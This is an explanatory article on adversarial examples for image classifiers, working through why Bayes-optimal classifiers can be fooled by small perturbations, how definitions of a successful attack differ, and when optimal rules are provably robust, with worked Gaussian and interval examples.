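# Why Bayes-optimal classifiers can be fooled by small perturbations, and when they are provably robust

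## The most accurate classifier possible and what it means to fool it

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as labelling a photograph "cat" or "dog". An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers found such examples for image-recognising neural networks more than a decade ago, and the many fixes proposed since then have not solved the problem. Networks are still far less robust than human vision, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

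Researchers have proposed many conflicting explanations for why small perturbations fool classifiers. Richardson and Weiss (2020) sort these into two broad groups in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*. Some researchers hold that vulnerability is in some sense inevitable, because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or because every classifier learns from limited data. Others regard it as a defect of current networks and training methods that better ones would avoid.

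The Bayes-optimal classifier helps separate these explanations. It is the rule with the lowest possible error rate on data from a given distribution. It does not depend on a training set or a network design, so neither can cause its weaknesses. If a tiny change to the input still flips its answer, the cause must be the distribution itself or the definition of an attack. Some distributions make the optimal classifier fragile and others make it provably robust, but a surprising amount of the disagreement in the literature comes from differing definitions of an attack.

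### The Bayes-optimal rule

Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) introduces the rule with the task of predicting the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, using only the number of rings in its shell. Anyone with access to the whole population can count the males and females at each number of rings and predict whichever sex is more common. In the book's example, males are the majority up to eight rings and females from nine upwards, so the best rule is a threshold between eight and nine. It still makes many mistakes, because the numbers of males and females are close at most ring counts, but no other rule based only on ring count can make fewer.

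The general version replaces counts with probabilities. Call the classes 0 and 1. Each has a prior probability, π₀ or π₁, which is its share of the population, and a density, p₀(x) or p₁(x), which describes how its members spread over the possible inputs x. Bayes' theorem combines these into the posterior probability of class 1, that is, the probability that an input found at x belongs to class 1:

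η(x) = π₁p₁(x) / (π₀p₀(x) + π₁p₁(x)).

The Bayes-optimal classifier outputs 1 where η(x) is at least ½ and 0 elsewhere. With equal priors, it picks the class whose density is higher at x.

To see why no rule can beat it, fix one input x. Answering 1 there is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and answering 0 is wrong with probability η(x). The ordinary error of a classifier, meaning the probability that it misclassifies an unperturbed input from the distribution, is the average of these pointwise error probabilities over all inputs. Nothing ties the answer at one input to the answer at another, so the way to minimise the average is to take the smaller of the two numbers at every x separately. What remains is the Bayes error, the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). It is zero only if the classes do not overlap. (Where η(x) is exactly ½ the two answers are equally good, and one may choose either.)

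A one-dimensional example will be useful several times below. Let class 0 follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and class 1 a normal distribution with mean s and the same σ. The logarithm of p₁(x)/p₀(x) is then a linear function of x, so the optimal rule is again a threshold, at

s/2 + (σ²/s) · log(π₀/π₁).

With equal priors, the threshold is halfway between the means, and the Bayes error is Φ(−s/2σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For s = 4 and σ = 1, the threshold is 2 and the Bayes error is about 2.3%. If class 1 is only a tenth of the population, the threshold rises to about 2.55, because an input must lie further to the right before class 1 becomes more likely than the other class.

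All of this assumes that we know the densities. Nobody knows them for photographs, so the rule serves mostly as a benchmark, and experiments with it need data from a known distribution. Despite the similar name, a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting of them, is not necessarily a Bayes-optimal classifier. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) broke such networks with relatively simple attacks.

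### Small changes and robust error

Two measures of the size of a change are standard. The ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, each of which can run from 0 to 1. Shifting every coordinate by 8/255, or about 0.03, gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, while changing a single coordinate from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms.

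The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in the chosen norm. As Salvatore and colleagues report, the most common choice for CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 in ℓ∞. Robust error is then the probability that the attacker can succeed somewhere within the budget:

robust error = P(some x′ within ε of X has f(x′) ≠ Y).

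Here X is an input from the distribution, Y is its label and f is the classifier. The attacker may leave the input unchanged, so robust error is never lower than ordinary error.

The definition covers every point in a ball around X, and no experimenter can search the whole ball. In practice, researchers run a set of strong attack programs and count the inputs on which they all fail. A better attack might have succeeded on some of those inputs, so the measured robust error is only a lower bound on the real one. Even this lower bound can reach 100%. Salvatore and colleagues took a conventionally trained network that classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and under attack at the usual perturbation budget it classified none of them correctly.

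### Where the difference comes from

A short argument accounts for the whole gap between the two numbers. Suppose the attacker can find some x′ within ε of x with f(x′) ≠ y. If f already misclassified x, the attacker did not have to do anything, and the case belongs to ordinary error. If f classified x correctly, then f(x) = y while f(x′) ≠ y, so the answer changes somewhere between x and x′. The decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the answer switches, therefore comes within ε of x. These cases exclude each other and cover everything, so their probabilities add:

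robust error = ordinary error + P(f(X) = Y, and X lies within ε of the decision boundary).

The identity appears in this form in Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, where the last term goes by the name of boundary error. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, proved a version that holds for any notion of distance and that splits the boundary error by class. Let A be the region in which the classifier answers 1. The boundary error is then

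π₀ · P₀(X is outside A but within ε of it) + π₁ · P₁(X is inside A but within ε of the outside),

where P₀ and P₁ are probabilities within class 0 and class 1. One can picture two strips of width ε, one on each side of the boundary. Class-0 data count in the strip on the class-0 side, class-1 data in the other. Bungert and colleagues treat the sum, divided by ε, as a weighted perimeter of A. A boundary that is long, or that runs through a crowded part of the input space, costs more than one that is short or that runs through empty space. (Their attacker must move by strictly less than ε, whereas the formula above also allows a move of exactly ε. This makes a difference only when a positive share of the data lies at exactly that distance.)

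Ordinary error contains no such distance. It depends on which side of the boundary the data fall, and it takes no account of how far away they are. The two normal distributions make this concrete. With equal priors, an attacker with budget ε can defeat the optimal threshold on any class-0 input above s/2 − ε, and likewise for class 1 from the other side, so the robust error is Φ(−(s/2 − ε)/σ). Now stretch or shrink the whole picture, means and spreads together, while the budget stays at 1:

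| Distance between means (s) | Standard deviation (σ) | Ordinary error | Robust error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 50% |

The classifier is optimal in every row, and its accuracy never changes because it depends only on s/σ. Yet a change of units alone can take the classifier from nearly robust to useless under attack. Minimising ordinary error therefore does not control robust error, unless the distribution happens to keep the data away from the boundary.

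Zhang and colleagues built an extreme case. Inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. With ε = 0.05 there are twenty stripes. The Bayes-optimal classifier labels every stripe correctly, so its ordinary error is zero. Yet every input lies within ε of a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A rule that answers "positive" to everything is wrong half the time, but it has no decision boundary, so its robust error is also 50%. No rule does better here, so this one is robust-optimal, meaning it has the lowest possible robust error at a given budget. Robust-optimal classifiers are generally harder to find than Bayes-optimal ones because, as Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) note in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, one can no longer choose the best label for each input separately.

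It is not obvious that anything has gone wrong in the striped example. When the attacker pushes an input from a negative stripe into a positive one, the Bayes-optimal classifier answers "positive", which is the correct answer for the input's new location.

### Three meanings of a successful attack

Papers on adversarial examples define a successful attack in different ways, and many leave the definition implicit. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) grouped these definitions by what each compares the classifier's answer at the perturbed input to. Here c(x) is the true label of x.

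- Prediction change: f(x′) differs from f(x), the classifier's own earlier answer.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) differs from c(x), the true label of the original input.
- Error region: f(x′) differs from c(x′), the true label of the perturbed input.

Robust error as defined above is the corrupted-instance version. The three versions agree when the classifier is right about the original input and the true label stays the same throughout the ball around it. Both conditions often hold when a person's judgement determines the true label and the perturbed image looks unchanged to that person, which is presumably why so many authors have not chosen between the versions.

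Outside those conditions, they differ. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the true label is 1 from 0.5 upwards, and the attacker can shift an input by at most 0.05. A flawed classifier switches its answer at 0.6, and a perfect one switches at 0.5. The share of inputs open to attack for each classifier is as follows.

| What counts as an attack | Flawed classifier | Perfect classifier |
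|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 10% | 10% |
| Corrupted instance | 15% | 10% |
| Error region | 20% | 0% |

For the flawed classifier, prediction change counts the inputs within 0.05 of its boundary, from 0.55 to 0.65. The corrupted-instance definition counts the inputs it already misclassifies, from 0.5 to 0.6, and the correctly classified ones from 0.6 to 0.65. The error-region definition counts all inputs from 0.45 to 0.65, because the attacker can move any of them into the misclassified interval. The two classifiers are equally vulnerable under prediction change, but the perfect classifier cannot be successfully attacked under the error-region definition.

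Such gaps also occur outside toy examples on a line. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs made of random bits, where the true label is 1 exactly when certain relevant bits are all 1. The learned rule has the same form but may list the wrong bits. If it lists 100 bits and the truth depends on only five, the rule is very robust when measured by the flips needed to change its prediction, about 50 on average by their formulas, but fragile when measured by the flips needed to push an input into the error region, which is at most six.

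Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default because it alone guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the input it actually receives. But labels for perturbed inputs are usually unavailable, so robustness under this definition usually can't be measured. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) cites this difficulty as a reason for caution about the definition and adopts the corrupted-instance version. A deeper problem is that when the classes overlap, an input has no single true label, only a probability of each class. The obvious substitute is the more probable class, but the Bayes-optimal classifier always predicts that class, so under this definition no perturbation could fool it, whatever the distribution.

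### Changes that alter the true label

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, reach a similar conclusion. They object that the usual definition of robust error assumes the label is constant throughout the ball around each input. Suppose two points closer together than ε have labels 1 and −1. A classifier that is right about both must change its answer between them, and robust error counts that change as a mistake. The paper argues that much of the reported conflict between accuracy and robustness is an artifact of this definition.

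Their remedy is to add a reference classifier g, which for pictures might be the human visual system. A perturbation counts as adversarial for f only if f and g agree on the original input and the perturbation changes f's answer but not g's. If f and g disagree on the original input, that is an ordinary mistake and does not count. Adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which such a perturbation exists within the budget. In the example on the line, with g as the true rule, only the inputs from 0.6 to 0.65 qualify for the flawed classifier, so its adversarial risk is 5%, while the perfect classifier's is zero.

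The main theorem assumes that g is itself Bayes-optimal and that the search ranges over all classifiers, with no restriction to, say, a particular network design. Then any classifier that minimises

ordinary error + λ · adversarial risk

is Bayes-optimal, for every weight λ from zero upwards. The proof takes a few lines. Put f = g. No perturbation can make f disagree with g, so the adversarial risk is zero, and the ordinary error is already the Bayes error. Both terms have reached their lowest possible values at once. Any other minimiser must match that total, and since neither term can go lower, its ordinary error must equal the Bayes error too. Suggala and colleagues extend the result to the logistic loss, a smooth stand-in for counting errors that is common in training, provided that the posterior probability keeps a fixed distance from ½. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*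 (2023) contains a theorem of the same form for data on graphs.

Suggala and colleagues show that under the usual definition, which lacks this exclusion, the Bayes-optimal classifier still minimises the combined objective if it satisfies a margin condition: with probability 1, its answer is constant throughout the ball of radius ε around an input. If no Bayes-optimal classifier has such a margin, then for large enough λ the minimisers are less accurate than the Bayes-optimal classifier.

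Their illustration uses two squares of side 2 in the plane, centred at −2 and +2 on the horizontal axis, with the data uniform over both. In the right-hand square 70% of the labels are positive, and in the left-hand one 30%. A vertical boundary through zero is optimal, with an error of 30%, and it is at least 1 away from all the data, so an attacker with a budget below 1 cannot increase that error. In the striped example, by contrast, the optimal classifier never erred on unperturbed inputs but had no robustness. When linear classifiers were fitted to 100,000 samples, the ordinary error stayed at 30% for ℓ∞ budgets up to 1, and beyond that it could rise when λ was large.

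The theorem is correct, but its conclusion is almost contained in its premise, which makes g both the Bayes-optimal rule and the standard for whether an input has "really" changed. Suggala and colleagues defend this by arguing that people supply the labels in many tasks, so the human is the Bayes-optimal classifier. That is reasonable when someone looks at a finished picture and says what it shows. It is much less so when the label comes first and the input follows from it, as with a snail's sex, which doesn't depend on what an observer concludes from its shell.

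In such cases, an imperceptible change can make the most probable label under the densities differ from the label a person would give. Suppose that nearly all the photographs in one class come from a camera that leaves a faint, regular pattern in the pixels, while the other class includes photographs with and without the pattern. Removing the pattern may make the other class far more probable, even though a person will see the same picture as before. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that standard image datasets contain highly predictive features that people cannot perceive. They describe adversarial vulnerability as a human-centred phenomenon because these features are as good for accuracy as any others. Richardson and Weiss constructed face images on which an imperceptible perturbation reverses the optimal classifier's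 answer.

The argument of Suggala and colleagues therefore has a problem with such images whichever reference classifier g it uses. If g is the Bayes-optimal rule, the perturbation does not count as adversarial, even though a person would see no reason for the answer to change. If g is a person's judgement, the perturbation does count, but g is no longer Bayes-optimal and the theorem does not apply. They acknowledge that the trade-off returns when the reference classifier is not Bayes-optimal, with λ setting the balance. Their argument is still a sound warning about large perturbation budgets. When the permitted change is big enough to turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, a classifier may have a high robust error only because it correctly changes its answer.

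Richardson and Weiss count an attack as successful if it changes the classifier's prediction, which they consider the most common and most practical definition. This definition requires no label for the perturbed input and no reference classifier. For an optimal classifier, the probability of a prediction change is also close to the boundary error. Such a classifier is right with probability at least ½ at every input, so it correctly classifies at least half of the inputs near the boundary. The boundary error is therefore between half and all of the probability of a prediction change. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove a two-sided bound of this kind for arbitrary classifiers, with an extra term for the amount by which the ordinary error exceeds the Bayes error. For the two normal distributions with s = 4, σ = 1 and a budget of 1,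 the probability of a prediction change is 15.7% and the boundary error is 13.6%.

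## Where the data leave the optimal decision open

A Bayes-optimal rule minimises average error, and inputs that never occur don't affect that average, so the rule can give them any label. When the data occupy only part of the input space, many rules are therefore Bayes-optimal. They agree where data occur but can disagree elsewhere, and an attacker can move an input into a region without data. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) likewise states that, when attacks are judged against a true label, a Bayes-optimal rule has no adversarial examples if the data fill the domain but can have them if the data leave part of it empty.

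Suppose classes A and B are equally common, with A uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and B uniform on the interval from 3 to 4. A rule that labels points A below some switch point and B above it has zero ordinary error for every switch point between 1 and 3, but its robustness depends on which one we choose.

| Switch point | Ordinary error | Withstands every change smaller than | Robust error at ε = 0.9 |
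|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0.5 | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 2.8 | 0% | 0.2 | 35% |

Only the midpoint withstands every change smaller than 1. Nothing in the ordinary error favours it.

Optimality also leaves some freedom inside the support, because single points have probability zero. Reversing the midpoint rule's answer on every rational number leaves the ordinary error at zero, because the rational numbers are countable and a distribution with a density gives them no probability. But every input has a rational number from its own interval within any positive distance, so the robust error is 100% at every budget above zero. In ordinary classification, two rules that differ only on a set of probability zero count as the same rule. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, points out that this convention fails under attack, since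 two such rules can have different robust errors, and proposes a stricter notion of equivalence for robust-optimal classifiers.

Forbidding the attacker to rely on isolated points would rule out the example. Bungert and colleagues study that weaker attacker as an intermediate step, but the problem they set out to solve allows any point in the ball. The example also can't be run on a computer, because every number a computer stores is rational. A cruder version that can be run reverses the midpoint rule's answer on an interval one millionth wide around every multiple of 0.01. The ordinary error rises to 0.01%, about one mistake in a test set of 10,000, yet every input is within 0.005 of a wrong answer.

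Ties, where both classes are equally probable, are a third case in which the data leave the optimal decision open. Bungert and colleagues mention arbitrary answers at such inputs as a potential source of fragility. Suppose inputs are uniform from 0 to 3, with class 0 certain below 1, class 1 certain above 2, and both equally likely in between. Any labeling of the middle interval gives the same ordinary error. A single switch well inside that interval adds a boundary error of ε/3, while nine switches there, more than 2ε apart, add nine times as much. In *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bungert and Stinson studied how robust-optimal classifiers behave as the budget shrinks to zero. Under their conditions, the limit is a Bayes-optimal classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter, which here means a single switch. Their result resolves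 ties, but it assumes that data occur throughout the domain, so it doesn't determine the decision in gaps without data.

### A gap between the classes is enough

The midpoint rule in the first example assigns each input to the class whose data are nearer, and this works in any number of dimensions. Let d(x, S) be the distance from x to the nearest point of a set S, measured in the norm that bounds the perturbation. Let S_A and S_B be the supports of the two classes, and suppose they are at least 2r apart. Then the rule that assigns x to A when d(x, S_A) ≤ d(x, S_B), and to B otherwise, is Bayes-optimal and withstands every perturbation smaller than r.

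To prove it, take an input x from class A. It lies in S_A, so d(x, S_A) = 0, while d(x, S_B) is at least 2r. The rule answers A, correctly, and the same argument covers class B. The ordinary error is therefore zero, which no rule can beat. Now let the attacker move x to a point x′ at a distance δ < r. By the triangle inequality, this changes the distance to any set by at most δ, so

d(x′, S_A) ≤ δ < r and d(x′, S_B) ≥ 2r − δ > r.

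The moved input is still nearer to S_A, so the answer stays the same. A move of exactly r can end in a tie, as at the point 2 in the example, so the guarantee covers only moves smaller than r.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved a theorem of this kind for any number of classes. For two classes, they obtain the rule from the sign of the score

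(d(x, S_B) − d(x, S_A)) / 2r.

The score is at least 1 on class-A data and at most −1 on class-B data, and moving a point by δ changes its score by at most δ/r, so an attacker must move a point at least r to flip the sign. (A function whose rate of change is limited in this way is called Lipschitz.) Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness need not trade off when the classes are separated, and they report that several standard image datasets appear to be separated at the perturbation sizes usually tested.

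With a smaller gap, every rule has a robust error above zero at budget r. If a point of S_A and a point of S_B are less than 2r apart, their midpoint is less than r from both. Whatever label a rule assigns to the midpoint is wrong for one of the two classes. The attacker can move all of that class's data close enough to its point to the midpoint, and those data have positive probability.

A Bayes-optimal classifier can be as robust as it is accurate even when the class supports overlap. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, show that the lowest possible robust error equals the Bayes error exactly when some Bayes-optimal classifier has no data within the perturbation budget of its decision boundary. Such a classifier has zero boundary error. If every Bayes-optimal classifier has data that close to its boundary, each has a positive boundary error,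 and all other classifiers exceed the Bayes error even without an attack. Suggala and colleagues' example of two squares with 30% label noise meets the condition for equality at budgets below 1.

### Choosing the most robust optimal rule

The gap between classes can be narrow in one part of a distribution and wide in another. Chowdhury and Urner illustrate this with four equally likely points in the plane, two of each class. The classes are 0.2 apart on the left and 1.1 apart on the right. A horizontal boundary at height 1 classifies all four points correctly and withstands every change smaller than 0.1, the most any rule can guarantee for all of them, so it is perfect by the fixed-budget standard. But on the right it passes within 0.1 of a point, even though the gap there allows a much larger margin. The table compares this boundary with the rule that assigns the label of the nearest data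 point, using straight-line distances.

| Data point | Class | Distance to the horizontal boundary | Distance to the nearest-data boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (−1, 1.1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

Two pairs of researchers independently proposed the nearest-data rule as the natural choice among Bayes-optimal classifiers. Let R₁ be the part of the support where class 1 is more probable, and R₀ the part where class 0 is. The rule gives the Bayes-optimal answer inside the support, and outside it answers 1 if R₁ is nearer and 0 if R₀ is nearer. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, call this the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes-optimal classifier, and Chowdhury and Urner call it the margin-canonical Bayes predictor. The two versions differ slightly in how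 they handle ties. Both also need the posterior probability to be well behaved at individual points, since otherwise the definition of R₀ and R₁ brings back the problem with the rational numbers.

The two pairs measure robustness differently. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give each data point x in R₁ its own region,

V(x) = all x′ that are nearer to x than to any data where class 1 is not the more probable class,

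and do the same for R₀ with the classes exchanged. An input at an exact tie gets no protection beyond itself. Inside V(x) the rule never changes its answer: x′ is nearer to x than to the other side, so it is certainly nearer to R₁ as a whole. An attacker who must stay within V(x) therefore achieves nothing, and the probability of a correct answer under attack equals the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier.

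They add a theorem meant to show that these regions are as large as they can be: no equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger regions at every data point. But the limit applies only to data that face each other across a gap. In the interval example, the region of the input 1 is everything below 2, and extending it would take points from the region of the input 3. The region of the input 0.5 ends at 1.75, but the rule answers A up to 2, so the region could be enlarged without changing the rule. A classifier can also be more robust than the nearest-data rule in one place by being less robust in another, as Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri acknowledge. In the four-point example, the horizontal boundary is farther from (1, 2) than the rule's boundary is, but closer to (1, 0.9).

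For each input x, Chowdhury and Urner take the largest ball around x on which the margin-canonical predictor gives the same answer. Their adaptive robust loss counts a classifier h as failing on x, with label y, if h(x) ≠ y or if h changes its answer anywhere inside that ball. In the interval example, the ball around the input 1 has radius 1 and the ball around the input 0 has radius 2. The margin-canonical predictor never changes its answer inside these balls, so its adaptive robust loss equals its ordinary error, which is the Bayes error.

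With either measure, accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. This is partly by construction, because the nearest-data rule both sets the required robustness and meets it. The same was true when Suggala and colleagues used the Bayes-optimal rule to decide which perturbations count. But the new definitions also distinguish between optimal rules. In the interval example, a switch point at 1.5 has the same ordinary error as the midpoint but fails the adaptive test for every class-A input. Chowdhury and Urner argue for this standard in the title of their later paper, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022).

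### What a learner can find from samples

A learner sees only a finite sample, not the supports of the classes, and a method that reaches the Bayes error as the sample grows need not reach a robust rule. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, show this with a histogram classifier, which divides the input space into cells, keeps splitting those that contain many points, and labels each cell by majority vote. In their example, the positive class is uniform from 0 to 0.25 and the negative class from 0.5 to 1. The cell between them never receives any data, so the classifier gives it the default label, negative. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can then push any positive input above 0.15 into the empty cell. If the classes are equally common, this affects 20% of all inputs, and more data will not help. The gap is 0.25 wide, so a decision boundary in the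 middle of it would have withstood the attack.

When the classes are more than 2r apart, the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, has a robust error that tends to zero at every budget below r as the training set grows. This is because, as the sample fills out the supports, the nearest training point increasingly comes from the class whose support is nearest. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested this classifier and the histogram on two interlocking half-moons without noise, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. As the training set grew, the nearest-neighbour classifier's robust error fell towards zero, while the histogram's approached 50%, probably because its cells shrank and left more empty cells next to the data.

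Noisy labels make the task harder. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) require robustness on slightly shrunken versions of the regions V(x) and study the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the k closest training points. For accuracy alone, k only has to grow without limit while becoming a vanishing share of the sample size n. For robustness, k must also grow faster than log n. Their counterexample for slower growth has inputs uniform from 0 to 1, and the probability of class 1 at x is x. Just below ½, class 0 is more probable, but any group of k neighbouring training points may contain a majority of class-1 labels by chance. The probability of this falls exponentially with k, while the number of separate groups is about n/k. If k grows no faster than log n, at least one such group is likely to occur and give the classifier a small patch of wrong answers just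 below ½. The patch barely affects the ordinary error, but an attacker can move a whole stretch of inputs into it. This is much the same defect as the tiny reversed intervals, produced here by an ordinary learning method.

Kernel classifiers, which weight every training label by its distance from the input, also converge if the weights fall off quickly enough and their range shrinks slowly enough. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two on circles with 20% label noise. The one with exponentially falling weights approached 80% robust accuracy, the highest possible, for all three region sizes. The one with polynomially falling weights had good accuracy but was less robust for larger regions. Each result averages three trials of only 20 test points, which is enough to illustrate the theory but not to measure rates.

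Chowdhury and Urner estimate the radius directly from the training set. For each training point, they find the distance ρ to the nearest point with a different label. They then sample random points from a ball of radius cρ around the training point and add them to the training set with its label. Balls of different classes cannot overlap if c is at most ½. They prove that one-nearest-neighbour classification on the enlarged training set still reaches zero ordinary error when labels are free of noise. The sample size in the theorem grows exponentially with the dimension, and the theorem does not bound the adaptive robust loss, so it shows only that the extra points don't reduce accuracy. With noisy labels, a wrongly labelled neighbour can make ρ, and therefore the ball, tiny.

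Chowdhury and Urner's experiments with small neural networks are encouraging on five synthetic shapes in the plane. On an S-shaped dataset, for example, the estimated adaptive robust loss fell from 35.2% to 3.9%, and the ordinary error from 4.4% to 1.7%. On six small real datasets, the adaptive loss improved on four and got worse on two. The adaptive loss estimates are optimistic, because they checked ten random points in each ball and did not search for the worst one.

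### When the attacker's budget is fixed

An adaptive radius suits someone who wants as much robustness as the data allow, but it is less useful against a particular attack. An attacker who can change every pixel by 8/255 will not make smaller changes where two classes lie close together. For the two normal distributions with means 4 apart and standard deviation 1, the data fill the whole line and the nearest-data rule is the usual threshold at 2. Its adaptive robust loss is 2.3%, the Bayes error, because an input at 1.99 has to withstand only changes smaller than 0.01. At a fixed budget of 1, the same threshold has a robust error of 15.9%.

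With a fixed budget r, the problem is to decide which data to protect. Following earlier work, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri describe the robust-optimal classifier as a choice of two regions, one for each label, that are more than 2r apart and maximize the probability that an input falls in the region matching its label. Data outside both regions go unprotected. Adversarial pruning, the corresponding method for samples, deletes the fewest training points needed to leave all points with different labels more than 2r apart. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that nearest-neighbour classification on the remaining points converges to the lowest possible robust error, again with an arbitrarily small reduction in the radius. On noisy half-moons, this method reached about 80% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.09.

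Chowdhury and Urner bound the extra error that can result from fixing the radius. Let Φ(r) be the probability that an input lies within r of the margin-canonical predictor's boundary. That predictor's robust error exceeds the lowest possible robust error by at most Φ(r), and the ordinary error of any robust-optimal classifier exceeds the Bayes error by at most Φ(r). If 1% of the data lie within r of that boundary, a robust-optimal classifier is at most one percentage point less accurate than the Bayes-optimal one.

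A slightly larger perturbation budget can abruptly change which rules are robust-optimal. In a simple example, half the data lie at one point and half at another, a distance 1 away, with different labels. Below a budget of ½, a rule with its boundary at the midpoint has no robust error. Just above ½, the attacker can move data from either point to the midpoint, so every rule has a robust error of at least 50%. A rule that gives the same answer everywhere is then robust-optimal, even though it misclassifies half of the unperturbed data. A rule that classifies both points correctly but has its boundary close to one of them is also robust-optimal. Once the budget exceeds 1, every robust-optimal rule misclassifies one of the two points.

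## Classes with equal spread, where the optimal classifier is provably robust

The robust rules of the previous section relied on empty space between the classes. Gaussian classes leave no such space, because their densities are positive everywhere. There is then almost no choice of optimal rule, and its robustness depends only on the densities. Richardson and Weiss prove two theorems in which the optimal rule is robust. Both assume equally common classes with the same amount of noise, and both measure perturbations in the ℓ2 norm.

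### Two round Gaussians

In Theorem 1, classes 1 and 2 are normally distributed with means μ and μ + d, and both have standard deviation σ in every direction. The distance between the means is D, the length of d. By the theorem, if σ is much smaller than D, then for almost all points, no perturbation smaller than D/2 changes the Bayes-optimal classifier's decision.

The proof compares the two log densities:

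log p₂(x) − log p₁(x) = (‖x − μ‖² − ‖x − μ − d‖²) / 2σ² = D(t − D/2) / σ².

Here t = d·(x − μ)/D is the position of x along the line through the means, with t = 0 at the mean of class 1 and t = D at the mean of class 2. The optimal classifier picks class 2 when t is above D/2. Directions perpendicular to the line don't affect the choice, because both classes have the same distribution along them. The decision boundary is therefore a plane halfway between the means, perpendicular to the line.

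A perturbation of length r changes t by at most r, and by exactly r only if it points along the line. Within class 1, t is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the input has. The problem is therefore the one-dimensional example from the first section, with s = D. A typical point has t near 0 and lies about D/2 from the boundary.

The classifier labels a share Φ((D/2 − r)/σ) of points correctly under every perturbation smaller than r. At r = D/2 this share is one half, so the theorem is slightly too strong if taken literally: about half of the points lie a little closer to the boundary than D/2. Almost all points are robust up to any fixed fraction of D/2, provided that σ is small enough. With the means 100σ apart, for example, 99.87% of points withstand every perturbation smaller than 47σ.

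*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that for two equally common Gaussians with means m and −m and any shared covariance matrix Σ, the lowest possible ordinary error is Φ(−√(mᵀΣ⁻¹m)). If the means are now 10σ apart, this error is Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. The robust error grows with the perturbation budget as follows.

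| Perturbation budget (ℓ2) | Robust error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003% |
| 2σ | 0.13% |
| 3σ | 2.3% |
| 4σ | 15.9% |
| 5σ | 50% |
| 6σ | 84.1% |

The typical perturbation needed is 5σ, and fewer than one input in forty gives way at 3σ.

### Small compared with what

Richardson and Weiss stress that the number of dimensions does not appear in this result. In their example, the means are two photographs of faces. Each is a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, so the space has 49,152 dimensions. To fool the optimal classifier, an attacker has to make large changes that a person can see and interpret. This fits the proof, because the shortest successful attack moves straight from one mean towards the other, blending one face into the other.

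The number of dimensions does, however, affect how large 5σ is relative to the noise in an image. That noise has a length of about σ√n in n dimensions, since its squared length is the sum of n contributions of about σ² each. For n = 49,152 the length is about 222σ, so a perturbation of 5σ is only about 2% as long as the noise. Random noise of length 222σ almost never changes the classifier's answer, because nearly all of it is perpendicular to the line between the means. An attacker can change the answer with about 2% of that length by directing the whole perturbation along that line.

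*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) points out that the same contrast holds for any linear classifier. If the classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of an image, with σ = 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original in any number of dimensions. A typical noisy copy is about 0.17 from the original in three dimensions, which is closer than the nearest error, but about 5.54 away in 3,072 dimensions, more than twenty times as far as the nearest error.

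A curved boundary cannot do better than the plane at the same error rate. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a rule misclassifies a share e of a round Gaussian cloud, with e below one half, then the median distance from a point of the cloud to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(e). The optimal classifier reaches this limit because its errors fill everything on one side of a plane, so no classifier that matches its error on each class can have a median distance above 5σ.

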